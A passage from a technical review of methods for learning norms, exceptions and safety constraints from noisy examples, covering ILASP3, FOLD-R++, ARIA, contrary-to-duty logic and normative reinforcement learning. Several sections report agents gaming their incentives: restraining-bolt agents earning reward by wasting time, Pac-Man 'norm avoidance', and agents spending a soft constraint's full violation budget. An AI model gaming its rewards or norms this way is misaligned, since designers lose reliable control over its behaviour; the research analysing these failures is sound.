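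One test used census records of 32,561 people to predict who earns more than $50,000. FOLD-R produced an average of 595.5 rules and was right 77% of the time. FOLD-R++, with a ratio of 0.5, produced an average of 16.7 rules and was right 84% of the time. XGBoost, a popular classifier that doesn't produce readable rules, reached 86%. FOLD-R++ differs from FOLD-R in other ways too, but the result suggests that many of the extra rules described chance patterns in the data. Some of these patterns probably remain, since one of the 13 rules that Wang and Gupta print for this data set applies only to 63-year-olds in farming or fishing who have plenty of education and large capital gains.

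None of these tests measures how well FOLD separates exceptions from noise. In a 2017 comparison with Aleph, an older rule learner, FOLD-R was 81% accurate on one set of credit records, while Aleph was 53% accurate. The two scored about the same on two data sets where FOLD-R found no exceptions. This shows that exceptions can improve predictions. Showing that the exceptions were real would have required adding known errors to the data and checking whether FOLD treated them as exceptions or as noise.

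### Paying for each exception

Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, let the learner leave some examples unexplained, at a price. Their system, ILASP3, gives each set of rules *H* a score:

score(*H*) = length of *H* + the penalties of all the examples that *H* fails to explain.

ILASP3 is guaranteed to find the rules with the lowest score among those it may consider. *A Model-Oriented Approach for Lifting Symmetries in Answer Set Programming* (2022) explains that, by default, length is the number of literals. Literals are the basic statements that make up a rule, such as "red(X)" or "not ab(X)".

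The score implies a minimum amount of evidence for an exception. Suppose an exception adds *k* literals and accounts for *m* more examples, each with a penalty of *w*. The length rises by *k* and the penalties fall by *wm*, so the exception lowers the score only if *wm* > *k*, or

*m* > *k*/*w*.

For the traffic lights, the exception adds "not ab(X)" to the main rule and a new rule, ab(X) ← siren(X), for a total of three extra literals. If every penalty is 1, ILASP3 adds the exception only when the examples include at least four ambulances. With one ambulance and one distracted driver, it treats both as noise and keeps "always stop at red". That rule is too strict, and a car that followed it would hold up the next ambulance.

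The threshold depends partly on the notation and partly on the penalty *w*. If the designer lets ILASP3 write "not siren(X)" directly into the main rule, the exception adds only one literal and two ambulances are enough to justify it. If the penalty is 10, a single ambulance justifies the three literals, but so does a single distracted driver whenever the records contain a word that distinguishes him. FOLD is guaranteed to get every example right, which amounts to an infinite penalty, so one example is always enough.

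ILASP3's acceptance of an exception depends on the number of examples that support it, not their share of the data. It would accept the siren exception based on four ambulances among ten vehicles or among ten thousand, provided the exception is never wrong. A learner that tolerates a fixed percentage of errors, as Gaglione and colleagues' does, can ignore those four ambulances once the data set is large enough, because they fall within the tolerance.

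Most exceptions are sometimes wrong, and then the size of the data set matters again, because *m* is a net figure. If the exception also covers drivers who stopped, each of them lowers *m*. Law and colleagues met this problem with CAVIAR, a data set from video of people moving around, where ILASP3 had to learn when two people start or stop meeting. The group of people meeting changes in only 22 of the 24,530 pairs of consecutive moments. With equal penalties, they say, ILASP3 would probably have learned nothing and treated the 22 changes as noise.

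With equal penalties for every error, a rule that catches all 22 changes but raises a false alarm in 22 of the other 24,508 cases (0.09%) does not improve the score. Law and colleagues therefore raised the penalty for missing each change to 100. Missing all 22 then carried a penalty of 2,200, so a rule that caught them all could raise false alarms in almost 9% of the other cases and still improve the score. ILASP3 achieved an F1 of 0.842, a measure that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of changes caught. OLED, a system designed for this kind of task, scored 0.792 but took 107 seconds, compared with 576 for ILASP3.

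### Noise at random

ILASP3 can learn accurate rules despite ordinary errors in its examples. In one experiment, it learned what makes a graph Hamiltonian, meaning that some closed route visits every node exactly once. Law and colleagues gave it up to 200 small graphs and deliberately mislabelled 5%, 10% or 20% of them. Averaged over 50 repetitions, the learned rules classified well over 90% of new graphs correctly even with 20% of the labels wrong, although ILASP3 needed more examples when there was more noise. In a second experiment, it learned travellers' preferences from pairs of journeys. Its accuracy was above 90% with 20% noise and just under 80% with 40%.

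In both experiments, the errors were random and not tied to any circumstance, so there was little benefit in learning rules to describe them. This is the easy case for telling noise from an exception. Neither experiment included a rare, genuine exception among the errors to test whether ILASP3 would discard it too.

When more than half the labels were wrong, ILASP3 often learned the reverse of the intended rule, such as "greater than or equal to" instead of "less than". Law and colleagues argue that a good learner should do this, and that seems right for a mislabelled data set. But in a town where most drivers ignore red lights, a learner that did the same would learn that red means go.

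### Who sets the penalties

Raising the penalty for rare examples worked for CAVIAR because the researchers knew that the 22 changes mattered. With norms, nobody can tell the learner in advance which rare violations matter, and raising the penalty for all of them pushes the learner to fit mistakes as well as justified exceptions.

A weighting scheme from the same paper can lead a learner to treat a mistake as a justified exception. To balance unequal classes, Law and colleagues multiplied a constant of 100 by the share of examples in the opposite class. Suppose 1,000 vehicles reach a red light, of which 990 stop, nine are ambulances that drive through, and one is driven by Dan, who is distracted and doesn't stop. Each vehicle that stopped has a penalty of 1, and each that didn't has a penalty of 99. The siren exception removes far more in penalties than its three literals add. But if Dan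 was driving at night, along with 90 of the drivers who stopped, the extra rule ab(X) ← night(X) also lowers the total. It removes Dan's penalty of 99 and adds only 90 for new errors and 2 for length, so the learner exempts everyone who drives at night.

Counting literals can't prevent this, because "night" is as short as "siren". *ABD* (2026), a benchmark in which language models propose exceptions to default rules, instead measures the simplicity of exceptions that work by how few things they mark as abnormal. That measure would favour sirens over darkness, but it would also favour an exception for Dan alone over one for distracted drivers in general.

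The penalties can be calculated instead of guessed. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues, 2025) adds the number of bits needed to state the rules to the number needed to state the examples given the rules. An unexplained example then adds more bits when the data are more reliable. If the rules are right about 88% of labels, as in the paper's small worked example, a label they get wrong takes log₂(0.88/0.12), or about 2.9, more bits to state than one they get right. At 99%, the difference is 6.6 bits. On the same scale, the porters' robot's 50-fold penalty for an exception is 5.6 bits.

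Sharma and colleagues compared their method with one that adds up literals and errors, which is equivalent to setting *w* to 1. Their method did about as well on noisy data and better when examples were few or unbalanced. But to favour general rules, it also penalises words more heavily when they apply to few things. This works against the exceptions that are easiest to miss, because "has a siren" applies to fewer vehicles than "drives at night" and so gets a larger penalty.

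### Exceptions as attacks

Alcaraz designed ARIA (Argumentative Rule Induction A-star) to find out what cancels a norm and what brings it back into force. It represents a rule and its exceptions as a graph. Each node is a possible fact, such as "siren = on", and an arrow from one node to another means the first attacks the second. One node, the target, stands for the conclusion, which in this case is that the vehicle stops. A fact that attacks the target is an exception, and a fact that attacks an exception is an exception to the exception.

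To decide a case, ARIA removes every fact that isn't true of that case. It then accepts the nodes that nothing attacks, rejects the nodes that an accepted node attacks, and repeats this until nothing changes. The conclusion holds if the target ends up accepted. A second special node, λ, can attack only the target, so facts that attack λ count in the target's favour.

ARIA builds the graph by searching. It starts with the target alone and adds attacks one at a time, always keeping the graph connected to the target. It ranks the candidates by

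number of errors + (number of attacks)/*N*²,

where *N* is the number of possible nodes, and explores the lowest-scoring candidates first.

Suppose ARIA sees 100 vehicles:

- 40 drive through a green light.
- 49 stop at a red light, and Dan doesn't.
- 8 ambulances with sirens on drive through a red light.
- 2 ambulances with sirens on stop at a red light at a railway crossing.

It records the colour of the light, whether a siren is on, and whether the place is a road junction or a railway crossing. Including the two special nodes, there are eight possible nodes, so each attack adds 1/64 to the score.

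| Attack added | Errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (every vehicle stops) | 49 | 49.00 |
| "Light = green" attacks the target | 9 | 9.02 |
| "Siren = on" attacks the target | 3 | 3.03 |
| "Place = railway" attacks "siren = on" | 1 | 1.05 |

For an ambulance at an ordinary red light, nothing attacks "siren = on", so ARIA accepts it and rejects the target, and the ambulance may go. At a railway crossing, ARIA accepts "place = railway", which defeats "siren = on" and leaves the target with no accepted attacker, so the ambulance has to stop. Dan is the only remaining error.

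ARIA leaves Dan as an error only because none of the recorded facts describes him. If the data also showed that Dan, and nobody else, was holding a phone, an attack from "phone = in hand" would remove the last error and add a penalty of only a small fraction of a point. In ILASP3's terms, ARIA's penalty for getting an example wrong is 64 times its penalty for adding an attack, and would be 6,400 times with the 80 nodes of its largest test, so any exception that fixes even one more example than it spoils is worth adding. Apart from the limit on the number of search steps, little stops ARIA from treating mistakes as exceptions. Alcaraz saw overfitting in a variant that also has support arrows, whose accuracy on new cases in heart disease data fell after a certain number of steps.

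Alcaraz compared ARIA with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier. Each learner trained on 70% of the data and classified the rest. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

| Data set | SVM | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| Voting in Congress | 95.6% | 95.7% |
| Breast cancer | 95.1% | 94.4% |
| Heart disease | 57.8% | 79.3% |
| Iris flowers | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| Wine | 99.1% | 91.7% |
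| Thyroid disease | 93.5% | 94.3% |
| Average | 89.5% | 91.5% |

ARIA's lead comes entirely from the heart disease data, where the SVM did unusually badly. On the other five data sets, the SVM averages 95.9% and ARIA 93.9%. That gap is still acceptable in exchange for a graph that people can read, but none of the six tasks involves a norm.

Alcaraz trained ARIA and its variant with support arrows on 200 decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare. Both reached 98.4% accuracy on the same test cases. In one dilemma, the car could spare two people crossing legally or five crossing illegally, and both graphs chose the two. ARIA's explanation included the fact that the number of children was the same on both sides, so a difference could have changed the decision. In the other graph, nothing could override the fact that the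 two were crossing legally. The graphs contained different exceptions despite their equal accuracy, so high accuracy doesn't show that a learner has found the right exceptions, particularly if cases where different exceptions lead to different decisions are rare.

### Missing words and bad excuses

FOLD, ILASP3 and ARIA can only express an exception in terms of the features someone chose to record. Without a record of sirens, they can't distinguish eight ambulances from eight distracted drivers. When Law and colleagues used ILASP3 to learn people's sushi preferences, they treated the rankings as noisy even though each participant's ranking was perfectly consistent, because people might care about a feature that wasn't in the data. Behaviour classed as noise may therefore have a reason that the recorded features can't express. One sign of a missing feature would be a rate of unexplained violations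 well above what carelessness usually produces.

Having the right words creates the opposite problem, because mistakes can have patterns too, as with the porters who panicked in emergencies. Suppose 30 drivers holding phones reach a red light, and 25 of them drive through. One ambulance with its siren on also drives through, and everyone else stops. With all penalties at 1, an exception for phones accounts for a net 20 examples and adds three literals, so ILASP3 includes it. A further exception for sirens would account for only one example and add two literals, so ILASP3 leaves it out. It therefore excuses the drivers holding phones and treats the ambulance as noise, which is the wrong way round. FOLD and ARIA would excuse both the drivers and the ambulance.

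Changing the penalty can't fix this, because the examples record what drivers did, not whether it was acceptable. The learner would need labels from a teacher, like the one the porters' robot could ask, or from a judge who corrects the learner case by case. With those labels, the ambulance would be the only case that didn't fit "stop at red", so FOLD and ARIA could learn the right exception from one example, and ILASP3 could if the penalty were high enough.

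Even with such labels, the learner may learn a sign of the justification instead of the justification itself. A siren is a good sign of an emergency as long as crews use it honestly. If a crew turns it on to get to lunch, a learner that relies only on sirens will count the trip as an exception, and a vehicle that follows the learned rule has a reason to turn on its own siren. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and gives an example from earlier work, in which a version of Pac-Man must not eat ghosts unless it is next to an orange one. Eating ghosts still earns it points, so it has an incentive to look for orange ghosts.

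## Rules that apply after a rule has been broken

An exception allows an ambulance to drive through a red light. A driver who runs the light without an excuse and hits a parked car must then follow other rules, such as stopping and leaving a name. These rules are called contrary-to-duty obligations, and logicians have struggled with them for more than sixty years.

### The manager and the budget

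The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the best-known puzzle about such duties in 1963. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) retells it with a manager:

1. The manager ought to review the budget.
2. If she reviews it, she ought to submit it for approval.
3. If she does not review it, she ought not to submit it.
4. She does not review it.

The list leads to a contradiction in standard deontic logic, the most widely studied logic of obligation, even though it sounds consistent. That logic separates ideal worlds, where everything is as it should be, from all other possible worlds. Something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world. Line 1 implies that the manager reviews the budget in every ideal world. Line 2 then implies that she also submits it in those worlds, so she ought to submit it. Lines 3 and 4 imply that she ought not to submit it, and no world can meet both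 demands.

One way to remove the contradiction is to read line 3 as a statement about ideal worlds too: in every ideal world, if she doesn't review the budget, she doesn't submit it. But she reviews the budget in all of those worlds, so this statement is automatically true, and so is "If she doesn't review it, she submits it." The logic therefore can't be used to work out what a manager should do after skipping the review, just as the porters' duty to log added nothing to G ¬*c*.

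Timing can also resolve some versions of the conflict. The manager ought to review and submit the budget before the deadline, and ought not to submit it afterwards. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025), which lists many of the solutions proposed over the past half century, points out that timing cannot resolve every version. For example, if a house ought to have no dog, but ought to have a warning sign if it does, the main duty and the back-up duty apply at the same time.

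*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar case, set in a town of cat lovers that forbids dogs. A house there should have a fence only if it has a dog, in which case the fence is required. Every ideal world is free of dogs and therefore of fences, so standard deontic logic cannot produce a duty to build a fence. A dog owner who builds one makes things better, but the world is still not ideal, and a logic that only sorts worlds into ideal and non-ideal cannot represent the improvement.

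### More than two grades

The repair is to rank the worlds. Calegari and colleagues compare worlds that differ in one feature at a time, and in this case the comparisons link up into a single order, from best to worst:

1. no dog and no fence
2. no dog, but a fence
3. a dog and a fence
4. a dog and no fence

In a given situation, a person ought to do what they do in the best world where that situation holds. The best of the four worlds has no fence, but the best of those with a dog has a fence. The two duties no longer conflict, because each is relative to a different set of worlds. The same method works for the manager, who submits the budget in the best world overall but not in the best world without a review.

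The ranking also places a fence without a dog above a fenced dog, because those two worlds differ only in the dog. The town may never have considered this comparison. For most purposes, three grades are enough: compliance, violation with repair, and violation without repair.

An exception changes the ranking differently from a rule that applies after a violation, and *A logic for default deontic reasoning* has an example of each. If someone kills, she ought to kill gently, but a gentle killing is still worse than no killing. The exception is that one ought not to kill Fido the dog unless he is attacking a child, in which case one ought to kill him. While Fido is attacking, killing him is the best option, and a person who does it has nothing to make up for. One can tell the two kinds of rule apart by asking whether the person should have acted otherwise in the same circumstances.

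The European Union's AI Act contains both exceptions and rules that apply after a breach, as Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025) show in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*. Article 5 bans police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places, unless it is strictly necessary for listed purposes. Police who use it within this exception have not broken the ban. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, but doing so doesn't make the original sale lawful.

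Two details of the Act would make a learner's task harder. The duty in Article 20 depends on what the provider believes or has reason to believe, so some recalls will happen without a violation. The duty to respond to a violation may also fall on someone other than the violator. If an organisation that certifies AI systems stops meeting the requirements that apply to it, Article 36 requires the authority that appointed it to restrict, suspend or withdraw its appointment. A learner that watched only the certifier would never see the authority carry out that duty.

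### Equal punishment for repair and neglect

An artificial agent that has to obey such rules needs some equivalent of the ranking. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, so the obvious way to enforce a norm is to punish violations. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) gave the agent a fixed penalty whenever a theorem prover could show that its action was forbidden in the current state.

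This worked for exceptions. In a small version of the game Pac-Man, an agent without norms ate 0.851 ghosts per game on average, and one with a norm against eating them ate 0.142. When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat the ghost, the average returned to 0.851.

Back-up duties were harder to handle. Suppose the agent can take one of three actions, *a*, *b* or *c*. It ought to do *a*, and if it doesn't, it ought to do *b*. Because it can take only one action at a time, the duty to do *a* implies a ban on both *b* and *c*. The prover treats the one-action limit as strict, so the ban defeats the back-up duty. The agent then receives the same penalty for *b* as for *c* and has no reason to prefer *b*. Making the penalty larger doesn't help, since it rises equally for both actions. Neufeld suggests grading penalties by how much of the set of norms an action violates.

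Neufeld also asks when an agent should still bear some blame for breaking an overridden norm. A parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital deserves no penalty, but an agent that caused its own dilemma may deserve one.

### Forcing the violation

A designer might want to know what a trained agent will do after breaking a rule, but a well-trained agent may hardly ever break one. If it never breaks the rule during testing, it passes the test "if the agent breaks the rule, it makes amends" without showing whether it would make amends.

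Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, test a duty that applies after a violation by forcing the violation. Their simulated drone carries medical material to a hospital across a windy grid, and each move has a 70% chance of going in the chosen direction. In this test, the drone has a duty to reach a checkpoint on its next move with a probability of at least 0.7. If it slips north towards a playground instead, it has a new duty to return to the start with a probability of at least 0.6, so that it can try again. The researchers make the drone go north, then verify the second duty from there with a model checker, a program that tests a formula against every possible course of events.

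In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's logic, an agent ought to do whatever all of its reward-maximising strategies would bring about. A designer can therefore use the check to find out whether the rewards lead the drone to make amends, but not whether the rewards themselves are right. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas report no figures for this test, and the grid is tiny.

Another of their rules allows the drone to fly over the playground if it visits the checkpoint, where staff inspect its cargo. They intend the checkpoint visit as a condition for permission, but the formula doesn't fix the order of the two visits. A drone that crossed the playground first and had its cargo inspected afterwards would also satisfy the formula, although that looks much more like a violation followed by a repair.

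### Restraining bolts

A restraining bolt gives a learning agent extra reward for satisfying temporal-logic formulas. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) found that this can backfire with conditional norms. An agent complies with "don't cut wood when you are at a tree" at every step it spends away from trees, so it can collect reward by wasting time. In one small example, the reward had to exceed 103 points for the agent to obey the norm, but stay below 60 for it to finish its task.

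Their version instead punishes violations, with a separate penalty for each norm. They tested it on a simulated merchant who gathers wood and ore and carries them to market through areas where bandits attack. The merchant must keep out of dangerous areas and, if attacked in one, must hand over the goods instead of fighting. The merchant loses 5 points for each step in a dangerous area and another 120 for failing to hand over the goods during an attack. Staying out is therefore better than entering and handing over the goods, which is better than entering and fighting, as in the ranked worlds.

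The bolt handles an exception by cancelling a penalty. A merchant loses 100 points for cutting wood, but gets them back if it has no wood. After training, the merchant with no wood cut wood exactly once.

In the test of the back-up duty, the map forced the merchant through one dangerous area, where it gave up its goods. It then avoided a second dangerous area, even though going through would have brought in more resources. It did so only because the norm was reset after each violation. Without the reset, the punishment would have continued after the first entry whatever the merchant did, so it would have had no reason to avoid the second area.

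The penalty for fighting is 24 times the penalty for entering, even though entering is the original violation, because the penalties reflect how much it takes to change the merchant's behaviour, not how serious each violation is. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), the same three researchers calculated the smallest penalties that would work, having previously set them by trial and error. These were 2.9 for entering and 67.7 for failing to unload, and the merchant behaved as before. A small penalty for entering is probably enough because a merchant that enters and follows the back-up duty loses its goods anyway.

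Such calculations quickly become impractical. For another pair of norms on the same small map, the calculation took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) therefore searched for good penalties by sampling, and trained neural networks on a larger Pac-Man maze. Three norms apply to Pac-Man there. It must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, it must not eat ghosts, and it must stop for a turn after eating one. The first norm has priority, so even a well-behaved agent has to violate the second.

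| Average per game | Ghosts eaten | Failures to stop afterwards | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no norms | 3.71 | 3.43 | 84% |
| DQN, all three norms | 0.86 | 0 | 77% |
| PPO, no norms | 3.64 | 3.39 | 85% |
| PPO, all three norms | 1.10 | 0.0032 | 90% |

DQN and PPO are two standard training methods. With PPO, the agent failed to stop about once for every 340 ghosts it ate. These results are reliable because they average 20 separately trained agents, each tested on 10,000 games. However, the agent lost only one turn by making the repair. A duty that required it to give up as much as the merchant's goods were worth would have been a harder test.

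The score sheet counts eating the first ghost as a violation, even though a higher-priority norm required Pac-Man to eat it. Neufeld's earlier theorem prover would have treated the same act as compliant. An observer who saw Pac-Man eat one ghost and pause could not tell which account was right.

### Enter, then log

The hospital robot has the same problem if porters take the isolation corridor in ten emergencies and log every entry. Emergencies may be an exception to the ban, with the hospital requiring a record of each entry. Or the ban may hold even in emergencies, and logging may be a duty to repair the breach when porters decide that the patient matters more. Both readings predict the same entries followed by the same records, so observing ten thousand such trips would not help the robot tell them apart any better than observing ten.

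The robot still has to decide whether it saw a justified exception or a violation. If it mistakes a violation for an exception, it will learn a rule that is too loose and think it may enter as long as it logs the entry. The opposite mistake makes the rule too strict, so the robot will take the long way round even when it is carrying urgent samples.

A costly detour could separate the readings. Porters who think that an emergency entry is wrong should be willing to lose some time to avoid it, while porters who think it is allowed should not. To put numbers on this, assume as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan do that the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to its value. Let *d* be the minutes a porter loses by taking the detour instead of entering and logging, and let *v* be the number of minutes the porter would give up to avoid a violation. Then

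P(detour) = 1/(1 + e^(*d* − *v*)),

with *v* = 0 if entry is allowed. The table takes *v* = 3 if it is not.

| Minutes lost by the detour | Detours if entry is allowed | Detours if entry is a violation | A detour favours "violation" by | An entry favours "allowed" by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% | 1.9 to 1 | 10.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 12% | 73% | 6.1 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 6 | 0.25% | 4.7% | 19 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 |

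Nearly everyone enters during a cardiac arrest, whatever they think of the rule, so even ten entries like those in the last row favour an exception by only about 1.6 to 1. The robot would learn much more from mild emergencies, such as a sample that is urgent but can wait two minutes.

The test works only if the robot knows how burdensome each option is for the porters. In the formula, a violation that porters would give up three minutes to avoid has the same effect as a log form that takes three minutes longer than the robot thinks. If porters merely hated paperwork, the robot would conclude that emergency entries are wrong. Oren and Meneguzzi warn that such differences in burden can produce false norms. The merchant's choices would be just as easy to misread. Its detour around the second dangerous area depended on a penalty of at least 2.9 points, so an observer who misjudged the value of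 the goods by a few points could miss the ban on entering or infer one that doesn't exist.

Sanctions provide a second test when the entry is logged. An unlogged entry is a violation on both readings, so a scolding after one doesn't show whether the entry itself was wrong. A scolding after a logged emergency entry is strong evidence that the entry was wrong. Silence is weaker evidence that it was allowed, because colleagues may forgive a violation that the porter has repaired. Suppose they scold half of all logged violations and 1% of innocent acts. One scolding then favours a violation by 50 to 1, while one silence favours an exception by only about 2 to 1. If colleagues always forgive a logged entry, their silence is not evidence either way.

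### Learning the back-up duty

The agents in the experiments above all received their norms in writing. Neufeld and colleagues say they work this way because it is hard to collect enough human demonstrations and to make sure that they show ethical or legal behaviour. This is even harder for a repair duty, because the learner needs demonstrations in which somebody first does something wrong.

A single search of the preprint server arXiv found no system that learns contrary-to-duty rules from demonstrations. The search did not cover the rest of the web, so one may well exist. Oren and Meneguzzi say their method leaves these rules out. Each of their norms applies within a task, such as travelling to Paris, and cannot refer to an earlier violation. They planned to add richer conditions later.

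Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's format comes closer. Each of their obligations has a trigger, a goal and a time limit, so it could express "once you have entered the corridor, log the entry before the end of your shift". The ban on entering would be a separate norm with its own probability, so their learner could become confident that logging is required while remaining unsure whether entry is banned, which is the right conclusion to draw from ten logged emergencies.

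The robot would still have to see some porters enter the corridor. If none ever did, it would keep the probability of a duty to log at its starting value of 5%, even if the duty were real. The hospital could use Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's method and lock the other route for an afternoon. The robot would then see whether porters log entries they can't avoid, but it would still need to see whether they take the other route when it is open to learn whether they think entering is wrong.

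## Learning safety constraints from demonstrators who cross them

Inverse constraint learning relies on the same kind of evidence that the porters' detours provided. The learner already knows the reward, a number that measures how well a trip went, ignoring any rules. It looks for rewarding behaviour that the demonstrator could have chosen but didn't, and infers that a constraint forbade it.

In *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) assume the reward is known because it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether someone is obeying a constraint, pursuing a reward or doing both. Fixing the reward removes that ambiguity, but any error in it can lead the learner to infer a false rule, as with the porters who merely hated paperwork.

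### Two gaps in a wall

In a simple example, a grid has a wall with two gaps between the start and the goal. The route through the nearer gap, cell X, takes 4 steps, and the route through the other takes 8. Each step subtracts one point from the score, but the demonstrator always takes the longer route.

Gaurav and colleagues find the constraint by alternating between two steps. In the notation used here, J(π, *f*) is the average total of *f* per trip under a policy π, *r* is the reward, *c* is the cost the learner assigns to each state and action, π_E is the demonstrator's policy, and β is the limit on cost.

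1. Find the most rewarding policy that stays within the limit, and add it to a collection Π: maximise J(π, *r*) over π, subject to J(π, *c*) ≤ β.
2. Change the costs so that even the cheapest policy in the collection becomes as expensive as possible, while the demonstrator stays within the limit: maximise, over *c*, the smallest J(π, *c*) for π in Π, subject to J(π_E, *c*) ≤ β.

In the grid, all costs start at zero, so the first policy goes straight through X. The learner then raises the cost of X, the only cell on the short route that the demonstrator never enters. The next policy has to take the 8-step route, as the demonstrator does, and the search ends. Gaurav and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this procedure eventually reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour. It may still learn the wrong constraint, since different constraints can lead to the same behaviour.

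Other versions use probabilities. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual assumption that a demonstrator picks each permitted path with a probability proportional to e raised to its reward. With no constraint, the demonstrator would take the longer route on only 1/(1 + e⁴), or 1.8%, of trips, compared with 100% if X is forbidden. Each trip by the longer route is therefore about 56 times as likely if X is forbidden as if it is allowed.

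### One trip through the forbidden cell

A hard constraint must hold on every trip. If the demonstrator takes the longer route 99 times and goes through X once by mistake, the probability of this record is exactly zero under a hard ban on X and about 10⁻¹⁷³ without one. A learner that considers only these two hypotheses has to conclude that X is allowed, despite the 99 detours.

Learners that use neural networks are usually less brittle than this. In the version Liu and colleagues describe, the network gives each step a number φ between 0 and 1 for how permissible it is, and the model multiplies a path's probability by the φ of every step. The value of φ for X that best fits one crossing in 100 trips is about 0.0002. This has the same effect as giving the demonstrator an 8.6-point penalty per crossing, so the learned constraint is a large penalty instead of a ban.

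A soft constraint limits the expected cost instead. Gaurav and colleagues give the example of the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy". A hard constraint applies this limit to each trip, while a soft constraint applies it to the average over all trips, so some trips may use more. If each crossing of X has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.05 per trip, the demonstrator's average of 0.01 is well within the limit, and the learner can keep assigning a cost to X despite the slip. This cost is a sum over bad steps, like the violation cost in SlimChance and CleaningWorld, but the soft constraint allows a certain amount of violation.

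An agent that maximises its reward will use that free amount. With a limit of 0.05 and a cost of 1, it would go through X on 5% of trips, five times as often as the demonstrator. Lowering the limit to 0.01 would make the rates match, but the agent would then be deliberately reproducing the demonstrator's mistakes. A limit on the average can also allow one very bad trip. For example, nine trips that use no energy and one that uses 30 units comply with the soft version of the energy rule. Gaurav and colleagues suggest that it might be better to use a limit that holds with a given probability.

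They also expect that if the demonstrator is not very good at the task, their learner will probably find some other constraint under which the poor performance counts as optimal. In their grids with slippery floors, a little noise in the demonstrations improved the learned constraint, but too much made it worse.

### Tests with imperfect demonstrations

Liu and colleagues' benchmark varied the share of demonstrations that violate the constraint. Its demonstrators are trained agents, because nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers obey. In the main test, a simulated two-legged robot earns reward for the distance it covers, and it can run backwards more easily than forwards. The constraint is that it must not go more than 3 units behind the origin. The researchers inserted random actions so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained violations, and compared four learning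 methods.

As the share of violations grew, agents trained on the learned constraints broke the real constraint more often and earned less reward before doing so. Two methods that rely on a classifier to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's were especially vulnerable. A maximum-entropy method that uses φ as described above was the most robust, although it too got much worse at an 80% share. But even with clean demonstrations, its agents broke the real constraint in 40% of runs, compared with none for VICRL, a method that Liu and colleagues introduced to learn a probability distribution over constraints.

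These violations were random, like the mislabelled graphs in the ILASP3 experiments, so they don't test whether a learner can recognise an exception. Liu and colleagues left open how to design a learner that copes with violations.

Measurement noise can also make a demonstrator appear to break a constraint that they obeyed. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger, 2025) studies this problem when the learner already knows the constraints and has to infer how much weight the demonstrator gives to each part of the objective. In one of its systems, the demonstrator moves a mass on a spring and may not push with a force above 0.55. Standard methods treat the limit as relevant only when the recorded force is exactly 0.55, which noise makes practically impossible. If the demonstrator pushes at the limit but the recorded force is 0.54, the learner wrongly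 infers that they were free to push harder and preferred not to.

Rickenbach and colleagues replace this all-or-nothing test with a gradual one, based on the size of the noise. The constraint has 16% of its full influence when the average recorded force is one standard deviation below the limit, 50% when it is at the limit, and 84% when it is one standard deviation above.

They tested this on three simulated systems (a spring, a pendulum and a small car), repeating each experiment ten times with ten demonstrations. The pendulum's true weights were 10, 5 and 7. With 5% noise, the standard method had a typical error of 8.60, larger than the 7.6 from guessing zero for every weight, while the new method's error was 0.86. For the car, the error was 373 with the standard method and 0.25 with the new one. A simpler fix, which treats every recorded violation as lying exactly on the limit, did slightly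 better than the new method on the spring (0.39 against 0.48) but hardly helped with the pendulum (8.50). It corrects readings above the limit but not those just below it, which are equally misleading.

This works because the noise has a known size and averages out. Averaging would not remove a deliberate crossing, because ten recordings of a porter who chooses to walk through the corridor would still average to a path through the corridor.

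**Caution versus reward.** When the demonstrations are clean but few, a learner must decide how far to trust behaviour it has never seen. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, point out that multiplying φ over a whole trip is a very strict test. If a trip has 100 steps that each look 99% safe, the product is only 37%, and a single unfamiliar step can bring it close to zero. After such a step, the agent has nothing to gain from being careful for the rest of the trip.

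The method, SafeQIL, scores steps one at a time and doesn't learn an explicit constraint. The more a step's state resembles the demonstrations, the more of the task's reward it earns and the smaller its penalty. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar step more highly than a comparable demonstrated one. An agent that strays can therefore still gain by returning to states like those in the demonstrations.

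People using a keyboard gave 40 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. None incurred any safety cost, so the experiment tests caution rather than tolerance of violations. The table gives the average reward per episode, followed by the safety cost.

| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | No constraint | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 / 0 |
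| Circle within a boundary | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 / 0 |

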